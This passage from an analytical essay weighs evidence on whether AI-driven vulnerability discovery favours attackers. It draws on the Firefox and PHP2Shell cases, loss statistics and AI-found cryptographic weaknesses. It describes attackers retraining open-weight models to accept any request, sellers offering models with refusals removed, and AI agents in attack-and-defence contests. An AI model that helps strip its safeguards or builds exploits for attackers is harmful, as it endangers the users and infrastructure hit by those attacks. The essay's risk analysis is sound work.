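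Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, even though the team spent about $100,000 on them too. Chrome's defences made a difference, though Ament and colleagues warn that attacks using better instructions or a stronger model might still succeed. Their success with Firefox depended partly on luck, because the attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw as well as the one that the fix revealed. Mozilla repaired the second flaw on 27 October, after the team reported it, which should make such attacks harder. But the search that produced the 271 fixes had not found it.

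This experiment doesn't prove that AI favours attackers, though people could easily quote it as if it did. Ament and colleagues write that they "aren't making claims about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance". They measured only the attackers' side, in one situation, and didn't count how many flaws the same models helped defenders remove.

Their main advice is to shorten the gap between a fix becoming public and its release to users. Suppose attackers need two days to turn a fix into an exploit. If the fix is public for 19 days before its release, they can use the exploit for 17 days before any user can update. If fixes become public at random times and go out in the next weekly release, attackers get an average of 1.8 days. If attackers need only 12 hours, the average rises to only about three days.

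In practice, a vulnerability can survive several releases. Mozilla released the six versions in Epoch's experiment roughly a week apart, and all six were still vulnerable. Fixes may stay in testing for longer than one release cycle, so Ament and colleagues recommend moving them out of testing faster and keeping them private until they are ready to ship.

Releasing fixes faster helps only if people install them. SafeBreach (2026), a company that sells security testing, compiled figures from other firms suggesting that 63% of critical flaws known to be under attack were still open after seven days. According to the same compilation, attackers exploited 29% of the flaws on VulnCheck's 2025 list of exploited vulnerabilities on or before the day they became public. Quick installation comes too late to prevent those first attacks, but it might prevent many of the first attacks on the other 71%.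 SafeBreach's product is more attractive if patching looks slow, so these figures are best treated as rough.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 defenders raced to fix two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, while attackers raced to exploit them. Under certain conditions, the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in.

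Greig (2026) describes the repair in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, and Tsai (2026) collects reports of the attacks in *PHP2Shell*.

| Date | Repair | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | An outside audit brings up one of the flaws, but work on a fix stalls | |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif reports both flaws, and fixing them becomes the top priority | |
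| 17 October | | An Amazon decoy server records an attempt to use the flaws |
| 19–20 October | | Rumours spread, along with a video that Calif published by mistake |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes | Several groups try exploits against decoys, starting hours before the release |
| 23–24 October | | A hacker breaks into most of the 24 firewalls that researchers later find compromised |
| 29 October | Deadline for US federal agencies to install the fixes | |
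| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws | |

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the case as a success because advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. AI does seem to have revealed the full danger of the flaws before attackers discovered it. OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits all found the flaws in their own audits, and nobody has reported an attack from before October. But PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since 2024. They couldn't agree on a fix, because each option risked breaking other software and nobody had yet shown how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. AI helped settle the disagreement by making the danger clear.

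After that, the repair took 71 days. Many businesses rely on the team that handles PHP's security reports, a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that a team member has to read every report and try to reproduce the problem before reaching a verdict. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, asks organisations that depend on PHP to help keep this work going.

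Software distributors had received the fix early, on condition that they kept it secret until an agreed time. One of them, Chainguard, released it to its customers hours ahead of everyone else. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports didn't hold up. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, which gives Lorenc some support, although Amazon couldn't tell whether such attempts would have worked on real systems. The early release protected Chainguard's customers, but it also let attackers study the fix while everyone else waited for it.

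Even after the release, many operators couldn't act immediately. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how they spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported mass activity by attackers soon after the release and many servers running outdated versions.

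Some of those servers will probably never get the fix. VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of these, or 15%, used versions so old that PHP's developers no longer repair them. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a fix. In the scaling model, half is also the point at which better tools on both sides stop reducing the average number of usable flaws. Cisco's estimate is for one pair of flaws, though, and fixes reach far more machines when software updates itself.

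The firewall break-ins show what an attacker can do in a gap of two or three days. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the security company Dream found the 24 compromised firewalls and linked them to a suspected Chinese hacker. The hacker had started with about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet and narrowed them to 240 targets. On 22 of the 24, the hacker only left a way to get back in. The hacker went further on the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream found traces of Claude Code and of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but these don't show how much of the work AI did.

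The attacks were much less damaging than many had feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported more than 50,000 attempts by 26 October but no widespread success, and said Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws. Three days later, the monitoring firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. In December, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted.

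Quick repair probably explains only part of the mild outcome. An exploit that worked on a test machine often failed on a busy real server, and most attackers would have had to adapt it to each type of target. Trail of Bits says it has built a more reliable exploit and kept it private. If a criminal had published one on 21 October, the outcome might have been much worse even with equally fast repairs. The response also caused disruption, as hundreds of websites went offline while their owners updated them.

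PHP's developers couldn't have gone much faster without taking other risks. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of the seven critical flaws fixed in PHP in November was left over from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell.

### Counting what is still installed

Firefox and the Glasswing ledger seem to contradict each other only because they cover different owners and different steps. Neither shows how many known flaws are still on real machines, which is what matters most to an attacker.

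The most useful figure would be the share of known flaws still unfixed on real systems in each sector on the day an equivalent open model appears. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, so its release could be used to calculate this figure. Investigators could list the serious flaws found with Mythos Preview by the day GLM-5.3's weights came out, then check the update records of a random sample of organisations to see which flaws remained on that day.

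The table gives invented results for three sectors, each using software with 200 known flaws.

| | Banks | Hospitals | Water utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and installed | 170 | 80 | 20 |
| Fixed but not installed | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Not fixed | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Share still installed | 15% | 60% | 90% |

With these results, a national average of 55% would hide the differences between sectors. The head start would have worked well for banks and hardly at all for water utilities. Hospitals would mainly need help installing existing fixes, while the utilities would also need their suppliers to write more of them.

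One such count alone couldn't show what the restriction achieved, because defenders would have fixed some flaws without it. Investigators could compare software whose makers had early access with similar software whose makers didn't. If the share still installed was 30% in the first group and 35% in the second, the head start made little difference. If the second figure was 70% instead, the head start helped a great deal, provided that the makers with early access weren't already better at repairs.

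Repeating the count whenever a stronger open model appears would test the long-run argument. For the argument to hold, the share of known flaws still installed would have to fall faster than the number of known flaws rises. If the number of known flaws doubled from 200 to 400 while the share still installed in hospitals fell only from 60% to 40%, the number attackers could use would rise from 120 to 160. The hospitals would have had those extra flaws all along, but attackers would now have a model that could find them.

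The main obstacle is secrecy. A list of unrepaired flaws is dangerous to share, and few hospitals want to publish which fixes they have failed to install. An independent auditor could hold both sets of records and publish only the totals for each sector.

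## Third point of difference: what a period without catastrophe shows

By early December 2026, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than three months without a publicly known cyber catastrophe. People who think the danger is exaggerated can cite this as evidence, as Lambert did after the first month or so. Supporters of infrastructure rules can reply that they never expected a disaster every few months. A short calculation shows how strongly the absence of a catastrophe supports either side.

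### Three quiet months

Suppose that catastrophes happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate. Then:

*chance of no catastrophe = e^(−rate × time)*

Here e is about 2.718 and the rate is the average number of catastrophes a year. If someone expects one every five years, the rate is 0.2 and the chance of a quarter without one is e^(−0.05), or about 95%. The chance falls to about 78% if they expect one a year.

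| Average rate | Chance of none in three months | Chance of none in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 years | 99.5% | 90% |
| Once in five years | 95% | 37% |
| Once a year | 78% | 0.7% |
| Once a month | 5% | almost zero |

Both people therefore expected the quarter to be quiet. Someone who started evenly split between "once in five years" and "once a year" should now give the lower rate a probability of about 55%. The calm would have to last about three years and nine months before it favoured the lower rate by 20 to one.

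The same three months without a catastrophe also put the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 12 catastrophes a year, because at that rate a quarter with none has only a 5% chance. For any period without a catastrophe, the yearly limit is roughly three divided by the period's length in years, so lowering it to one catastrophe in five years takes 15 years without one. In the earlier example of the power companies, the rules paid for themselves only if they cut the yearly chance of disaster by at least 0.26 percentage points. The country would need about 1,150 years without a disaster to show from that record alone that the chance was already below 0.26%.

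The absence of a catastrophe is even weaker evidence about the effect of a single model. If GLM-5.3 had doubled the expected rate from one every five years to two, the chance of a quarter without a catastrophe would have fallen only from 95% to 90%.

### What the same months can test

Three months without a catastrophe is strong evidence against predictions of frequent or immediate disaster. If one forecaster gave a 90% chance of catastrophe within that period and another gave 5%, the absence of one favours the second forecast by more than nine to one. A prediction of one catastrophe a week would almost certainly be wrong.

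Three months is also long enough to test claims about ordinary attacks. Suppose a country normally suffers 300 successful attacks a quarter and someone predicts that a new model will double that number. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 35, so a count of 310 would refute the prediction if the counting method hadn't changed.

Public warnings are often too vague for such a test. In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote that organisations had only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic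 issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the signers also expected a growing number of increasingly complicated attacks. Investigators could test that forecast with monthly counts if they could tell which attacks used AI. The claim that organisations had only months to prepare is harder to test because it has no end date, and because people who act on the warning may prevent what it predicts.

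How much a quiet period shows also depends on the assumption of a steady rate. Withers expects states to save sabotage for a crisis, so months without a crisis barely test that danger. Criminals also need time to learn a new tool, so the first quarter after a release is the least informative.

### The longer record

If three months are too short, we can look at decades. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) set out to estimate the economic cost of past cyber catastrophes, and Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* counts 24 of them since 1998. In The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, Johansmeyer sets a fairly low threshold of $800 million, adjusted for inflation, and leaves out attacks on a single company. By that definition, the world has had almost one catastrophe a year, and about four in five quarters should pass without one. The $50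 billion disaster in the earlier examples would be over 60 times the minimum.

Even 28 years of data don't give a stable picture. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, point out that 82% of the losses in Johansmeyer's dataset date from 1998 to 2004. The average yearly loss in those seven years was about 14 times the average since. Starting the count in 2005 therefore makes the world look much safer, and 24 events are too few to tell whether losses fell because of better security or luck.

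More data exist on losses to individual companies. Barbosa, Chen and colleagues, writing for the International Monetary Fund in April 2024, used more than 170,000 events collected by Advisen, a firm that compiles public reports of cyber losses. The median reported loss was about $0.4 million, and three-quarters were below $2.8 million. They also fitted a curve that engineers use for extremes, such as the worst flood in a century. For countries with more than ten reported incidents a year, they estimated that the largest loss to any firm in a country in a typical year rose from $58 million in 2017 to $141 million in 2021. The loss expected once in ten years in these countries rose from $536 million to about $2.5 billion.

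*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used an earlier version of the same collection, so the two studies aren't independent. Of the collection's 132,126 events, only 3,792 had both a loss and the company details the study needed. For malicious data breaches, the median loss was about $0.5 million and the mean about $25 million. The category that includes power plants and electrical grids had six usable losses in over 12 years, so this record provides almost no basis for estimating the danger to infrastructure.

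### Why the average won't settle

Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. The tail index measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. With an index of 1, losses ten times larger are ten times rarer. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two studies that put the index for cyber losses at 0.6 to 0.7, so losses ten times larger are only four or five times rarer. Malavasi and colleagues' estimates were mostly below 0.5, which makes large losses more common still.

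A made-up record of losses shows how this affects an average. In each row, the losses are ten times as large as those in the row above, and there are a fifth as many.

| Size of loss | Number of losses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3,125 | $3.1 billion |
| $10 million | 625 | $6.3 billion |
| $100 million | 125 | $12.5 billion |
| $1 billion | 25 | $25 billion |
| $10 billion | 5 | $50 billion |
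| $100 billion | 1 | $100 billion |

The average of these 3,906 losses is about $50 million, but only about $25 million without the largest one. Collecting more data doesn't make the average stable. A record five times as long should contain one loss of $1 trillion, which would raise the average to about $102 million, and a longer record would raise it again. The average of an ordinary dataset, such as people's heights, settles down as the sample grows, but this one jumps with each new largest loss and looks reassuringly low between jumps.

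Statisticians call this an infinite mean. Real losses are finite because the world has only so much to lose, and *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure that any real dataset comes from such a model. Analysts can avoid the problem by capping the largest possible loss, but the average then depends largely on the cap, and they can't tell from past losses which cap is right. In the example, the average is $50 million with a cap of $100 billion and $102 million with a cap of $1 trillion.

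Henderson and colleagues studied events with several victims, which matter more for catastrophes. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found over 150 such events behind more than 5,000 claims. Because insured losses only partly reflect economic losses, they used the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year, as a proxy for an event's size. Events ten times larger were about 5.5 times rarer, which again implies an infinite mean. But two other curves, under which giant events are rarer, fitted the data about as well. The curves differ most for giant events, and there are no data on events that large to choose between them.

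### Two failures that spread

NotPetya got into companies through accounting software that Ukrainian firms used for tax reports, then spread from computer to computer by itself. Microsoft had already published a fix for the main flaw it used, but NotPetya could collect passwords on one unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones. It demanded a ransom, but paying was useless because its makers had no way to keep track of the decryption keys.

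Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, traced the damage from the 2017 NotPetya attack through supply chains. Eight large listed companies reported costs totalling about $1.8 billion, from $15 million at the advertising group WPP to $670 million at the drug maker Merck. Their customers lost about $7.3 billion more, by a conservative estimate, and those with few alternative suppliers suffered most. Counting only the direct victims' losses would have missed about four-fifths of this damage.

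Crosignani and colleagues found that NotPetya had no significant effect on the suppliers of the companies it hit, or on the customers of those companies' customers. Many of the affected direct customers got by on cash reserves and bank credit. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers in ten days, and its staff handled 80% of the usual volume by hand in the meantime. However, the study leaves out firms in Ukraine and Russia, hospitals and government agencies, which include the intended victims and some of those for whom a delay is most dangerous.

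The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was caused by a faulty update to the company's security software, not an attack, and it crashed customers' computers around the world. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported that it disrupted one in four of America's 500 largest companies, including every airline among them and about three-quarters of the top banks and healthcare organisations. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) put the average loss at $6 million for a manufacturer and $143 million for an airline. The $5.4 billion total is an insurance company's estimate of direct losses, and it leaves out Microsoft and every smaller firm. Johansmeyer's dataset puts the loss from the whole event at $1.7 billion. Estimates of disasters that haven't happened should have much wider margins of error, since even these two estimates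 of a recent and heavily studied outage differ by a factor of three.

CrowdStrike's update reached more of the largest companies than NotPetya did, but it left their data intact. An attack that spread as widely as the update and was as destructive as NotPetya could be far worse than either, but neither case shows how likely such an attack is.

According to Johansmeyer, cyber losses may have a natural ceiling because people can reverse most of the damage. A hurricane leaves tens of thousands of places to repair by hand, often behind blocked roads, while software can often be restored from a copy. Johansmeyer adds in *Lights Out* (2025) that blackouts caused by cyberattacks have so far been milder and easier to fix than people feared, and considers one that affects tens of millions highly improbable. Switching off computers can also limit losses, and Henderson and colleagues mention that companies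 NotPetya hadn't reached did this as news of it spread.

Arguments like these are better evidence than the lack of a catastrophe so far, because engineers can check them. They can find out whether a utility still has manual controls and working backups. But the possible damage is more limited for some systems than for others, since reinstalling software doesn't repair a wrecked turbine or make a stolen secret private again.

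### A weakness that everyone shares

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, is one of the most widely shared dependencies. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, calls, Wi-Fi, cars and electrical grids among the things cryptography protects. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

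The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". They were therefore present in every year before 2026, and the lack of visible exploitation in those years did not show that the mathematics was sound.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 3 December, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the companies confirmed weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The experts may still be right, because a weakness isn't the same as a practical break, but the public evidence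 had clearly lagged behind what the laboratories knew.

On 2 December, US officials had said in a joint statement published by the NSA that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. An official said that bank accounts were not being drained (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026, *The world is not ending*). Also on 2 December, though, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Post-quantum methods are designed to withstand quantum computers, and they use different mathematics that doesn't have the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to make their own move in several years' time, but brought it forward to the first half of 2027.

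Officials can be calm about the present and in a hurry about the future without contradicting themselves. If they know what an attack costs and who can carry it out, they have much better evidence than three months without a catastrophe. Outsiders can't check that evidence, though, and the officials consulted the companies in forming their view. The announcement also gives a reason to hurry, because if two laboratories found weaknesses separately, a third may do so too. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

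Shared weaknesses also make a long safe record look more informative than it is. Suppose 1,000 banks each have a 1% yearly chance of a serious break-in. If the risks are independent, about ten banks are broken into each year, and a year with no break-ins is almost impossible. If all 1,000 depend on the same algorithm and the whole risk comes from its failure, 99 years in 100 pass without a break-in, and in the remaining year every bank is broken into. The average is ten a year in both cases. In the second case, a safe year is only one piece of evidence about the risk, though a regulator might count it as 1,000.

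### Better evidence than silence

Near misses are more common than disasters, so evidence from them accumulates faster. The break-in at Hugging Face was one, and OpenAI later concluded that it could have reacted sooner. PHP2Shell was arguably another. But it is hard to know how many near misses occur for each disaster. With 20 near misses a year, a ratio of one catastrophe per 100 would mean one every five years, while one per 1,000 would mean one every 50 years. Near misses are therefore better for detecting a change in the risk than for estimating its level. A rise from 20 to 40 a year would be a warning at either ratio, unless people had started looking harder.

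Exercises can measure how much damage a failure would do and how long recovery would take. Barbosa and colleagues note that the Bank of England began cyber stress tests in 2022 and that the European Central Bank planned one for 2024. A hospital could test how long it needs to rebuild its computers from backups, which Maersk had to do without a rehearsal. But an exercise tests only the failure its organisers thought of, usually with staff who know it is coming, and it can't show how often real failures will happen.

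Maps of shared dependence show how far a failure could spread. Crosignani and colleagues could trace NotPetya's effects because they had a database of almost a million links between suppliers and customers. The NSA's instruction to find and remove unapproved encryption requires operators to make a similar map of their own systems. But these maps have gaps. The supply-chain database covers mainly large listed companies, and few multinationals would have listed a Ukrainian tax program among their most dangerous dependencies. Even a complete map would not give the probability of a failure, and it would help an attacker choose a target.

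Insurers' models contain probabilities but disagree widely. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated that an attack on a major payments system could cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years. It put the expected loss at $140 billion, which implies a probability of 4%. According to The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*, Lloyd's acknowledged that attacks like this "have never been seen", so no claims history can support the 4%. If the probability were 0.4%, the expected loss would be $14 billion. Eling, Elvedi and Falco used a single model to estimate losses from six other extreme scenarios, and the results ranged from $0.7 billion to $35 billion. In the American Academy of Actuaries' *The economic impact of extreme cyber risks*, Eling calls such losses generally insurable but significantly uncertain.

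Claims data are also weakest for the largest losses. An insurer pays nothing above a policy's limit, so its records leave out the part of the loss that matters most here. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the CrowdStrike losses it counted. Claims from 2020 to 2024 also predate AI that could build exploits by itself.

Henderson and colleagues extended their curve beyond the data anyway. They estimated that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their records, costing perhaps $200 billion, would happen every 206 years on average. They consider that manageable because natural disasters of that size have been more frequent. But they got the figure by refitting the curve to 10,000 resampled versions of the data and averaging the expected waits between events. The standard deviation of those waits was 621 years. Averaging waits also makes an event look rarer than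 averaging yearly chances does. For example, if one fit gives a wait of 50 years and another gives 362, the average wait is 206 years. The yearly chances are 2% and about 0.28%, which average about 1.14%, or one event every 88 years.

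## Disputes in which the sides answer different questions

Better evidence about attacks, repairs and disasters would settle some arguments about AI and hacking, but not those in which one person is talking about the number of break-ins and the other about the chance of a blackout. Both could accept all the evidence and keep their conclusions.

### Chalmers's test

The philosopher David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when the two sides agree on the relevant facts and differ only about the words for them. In an example he takes from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel were,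 so separating the two meanings settles the dispute.

People often can't define the words they use, so Chalmers offers a test that doesn't require definitions. Both sides stop using the contested word and try to state something they still disagree about that was part of the original argument. If they can, they have a real disagreement and can discuss that instead. If they can't, the argument was probably about the word. For example, people arguing about whether someone is a murderer can stop using that word and still disagree about whether the accused used the knife. But those arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may find nothing left to dispute without the word "planet".

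Many disputes are only partly verbal, and how far depends on who is arguing. Two analysts who disagree about whether "AI favours attackers" may differ only in their choice of words, while another two may disagree about the facts. Banning the contested word to see whether the dispute survives can also fail as a test when the word is so basic that no others can replace it, as "good" might be in a language with no other moral term. So if two people have spelled everything out and still disagree about whether an outcome is acceptable, they may have a real disagreement about values.

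Two sides can also seem to agree because they use the same word differently. Anthropic and Z.ai both say they want to help defenders, but Anthropic means organisations it has vetted, while Z.ai means anyone who can download a model.

### "Fine" and "disaster"

Lambert wrote on 6 October 2026 that an open-weight Mythos Preview in April would have been "more or less fine". He still expected a clear increase in incidents and thought a leak would have been bad for society, but he expected existing risks to accelerate rather than jump suddenly to a new level.

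On 30 October, Lambert gave three examples of the warnings he had been answering. They came from Anthropic's Glasswing announcement, the podcast host Rob Wiblin's *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Lambert considered more reasonable than the other two.

| Speaker | Expected result if attackers had such a model | Left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 7 April | Harm to economies, public safety and national security that "could be severe" | How likely, and how soon |
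| Wiblin, 9 April | "An actual disaster" | How large |
| Mowshowitz, 9 April | Zero-days for essentially all software, and "chaos" | Who would suffer, and for how long |
| Lambert, 6 October | More incidents, sooner, without a breakdown | How many more |

Much of the disagreement disappears without the words "fine", "disaster" and "chaos", because all four expected attackers to do more harm. The remaining question is whether essential services would have failed. Lambert himself drew the line there, between technology companies having to work extra hard and "public infrastructure is actually going down". Wiblin came closest to predicting such a failure, by mentioning a flaw that could let the model crash essential infrastructure. Anthropic's warning allowed for such a failure but didn't predict one, so a month without one doesn't refute it.

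Wiblin was also uncomfortable with any company or government, even one he liked, having unrestricted access to the model, because it gave them too much power. Neither counting attacks nor keeping the weights secret addresses this concern.

An acceleration can be expensive even without a breakdown. Suppose a country's ordinary losses start at $100 million a month and grow by 5% a month, and a leak brings each month's losses forward by five months. First-year losses rise by about $440 million, from $1.59 billion to $2.03 billion. Now suppose the leak also adds a 1% chance of a disaster costing $50 billion, which adds $500 million in expected losses. One person expects only the acceleration and calls the leak tolerable, while another expects both and calls it reckless. There is a 99% chance that the disaster doesn't happen, in which case the year's losses would give neither of them a reason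 to change their mind.

Lambert argued from GLM-5.3, which does resemble Mythos Preview in ability. *GLM-5.3*, an article on the Donweb blog, reports 50 exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. But attackers got GLM-5.3 in late August, by which time defenders had spent more than four months working on the flaws Mythos Preview had found. In April, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*, maintainers had fixed less than 1% of those flaws. GLM-5.3's quiet first month could therefore mean that such models were never very dangerous, or that defenders benefited from the head start that Fasano and colleagues say Glasswing gave them.

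Researchers could partly separate these explanations by giving GLM-5.3 the April and August versions of the same programs and comparing how many working exploits it builds for each. They would have to allow for fixes the model had already seen in training. The result would show how much easier an attacker's work would have been in April, but not how many people would have carried out attacks.

A wave of serious disclosures followed in October. Häggström (2026), in *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster*, called the days after the PHP flaws became public probably the worst ever for cybersecurity. A week later, Lambert still largely stood by his view. He took a report that cyber incident responders were under strain as a sign that the system was working, and he gave little weight to a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance because that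 industry has always suffered large hacks. He and Häggström could agree about every event that month and still disagree about how bad it was, because Häggström was comparing the events with earlier weeks in computer security, while Lambert was comparing them with power and water outages.

Lambert's main concession was that "fine" suits people who already expected serious trouble from AI but, for anyone who didn't, understates what is coming. He meant an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. His earlier *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had called the cyber risk far more tangible than the fears people raised about open models in the days of GPT-4.

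Two factual questions remain after the restatement. One is what attackers would have done with the model between April and August. The other is whether essential services will fail in the coming year, and people have begun to give dates for this. In *The Hackening*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that many people at a small conference in mid-October expected the internet to become severely hostile within six to 12 months. Some of them advised preparing for interruptions to power, water and supplies. Mowshowitz recommends basic preparation as an inexpensive precaution, without panic.

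The dispute is also about values. Companies and volunteer maintainers would bear much of the burden of the change that Lambert describes, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. People differ in how much they would give up to avoid a 1% chance of something far worse.

Finally, the two sides disagree about who has to prove what. Lambert says that people who fear open weights have made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm, and that the evidence so far is against them. In April, Mowshowitz had put the burden on the doubters, writing that anyone who thought Mythos Preview was nothing special should find new flaws of the same quality with similar time and money.

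### Saxe's emergency

Around June 2026, Saxe published *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. On 1 July, he wrote that "the sky is not falling". Someone who read only the title and that quotation would think he had changed his mind.

The first post is about what attackers can do unobserved. Saxe explains that before GLM-5.2, an attacker who wanted a highly capable AI agent had to use a closed model through fake accounts while its developer recorded every request. If the developer noticed later, the records would reveal the attacker's methods, aims and targets. He thinks this risk helped limit attackers' use of agents. GLM-5.2 removed it, because a group could run the model privately on eight high-end chips and retrain it to accept any request. He predicted an underground market in access to such models, and said that attackers would probably begin large-scale automation "this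 year".

In the July post, Saxe instead examines how much attacks have changed so far. He cites reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They mostly describe AI improving methods attackers already used, especially studying targets and deceiving people. He sees no sign of the sudden crisis that supporters of restriction seemed to expect.

The two posts are consistent, because attacks can become cheaper and harder to trace before anyone sees more of them. They also recommend the same policy: getting AI to defenders quickly, even if attackers sometimes reach closed models too. In a third post from about the same time, *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe describes a release as a decision about who benefits more from which form of release. By that measure, June was alarming because attackers had gained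 a private agent just as American defenders lost access to Mythos.

The June post weakens the argument Saxe made in July, when he used attackers' failure to transform their operations as evidence that defenders have more to gain from AI. If the June post is right, fear of exposure was part of what had held attackers back, and GLM-5.2 had just removed that fear. Their failure to transform their operations before June is then weak evidence about the months after it. Saxe's optimism has to rest on defenders adopting AI faster, which he recommends but can't yet show is happening.

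Saxe also agrees with Anthropic more than either side's supporters might expect. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3, with its weak safeguards, significantly increases what malicious actors can do, and Saxe had written much the same about GLM-5.2. Saxe and Anthropic still disagree about whether restricting the best closed models helps. The disagreement is partly about facts, namely how much attackers would gain from a monitored model and how much defenders lose without it. It is also about how much weight to give the future. Saxe would accept some extra misuse now in return for better-defended networks later, but the clinics that attackers hit in the meantime may not be the ones that benefit.

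Saxe's prediction of a market has partly come true. In October, the links for Lambert's (2026) podcast episode, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, included two companies that openly sell access to models with their refusals removed. But a seller that runs the model could record its customers' requests, so buyers don't get the privacy that worried Saxe. The deadline for his larger prediction, that attackers would automate their operations, is the end of December. In a September review, Adrian Sanabria found that attackers were using AI for parts of their work but not yet for all of it.

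### Fifteen-minute contests

Experiments can have the same problem. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) set out to test whether AI is better at attacking or defending. They used capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice machines to find planted files.

In each of 23 matches, two teams had 15 minutes to attack each other's Linux machines and defend their own. The machines were identical, including their flaws. Each team had one AI agent to attack and another to defend, and all the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent started with only the address of its target. Teams scored points for captured files and for keeping their services running.

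Attackers got into the other machine in 28% of the 46 team runs, and defenders repaired at least one flaw in 54%. If attack and defence were equal, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But repairs often broke something. When Balassone and colleagues counted only repairs that left the services fully available, defenders succeeded in 24% of runs. When they also required that no attacker got in, defenders succeeded in 15%.

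Their match-by-match results also make it possible to count two kinds of success that don't require a repair (the last two rows of the table).

| Definition of success | Runs out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: entering the other team's machine | 13 | 28% |
| Defence: repairing at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| Defence: repair, and services fully available | 11 | 24% |
| Defence: repair, services fully available and no intruder | 7 | 15% |
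| Defence: no intruder | 33 | 72% |
| Defence: services fully available and no intruder | 18 | 39% |

In the same 46 runs, defenders therefore look far better than attackers, slightly worse or much worse, depending on the definition. Each definition fits some defender's needs. The owner of an online shop may care only that customers can buy things and thieves stay out, which is what the 39% figure measures. Someone responsible for the same machine next year would also want the flaw repaired, since a flaw that nobody found in 15 minutes may be found later. A bank might rather shut a service down than let a thief in, but four of the six definitions ignore that choice or count it as a failure.

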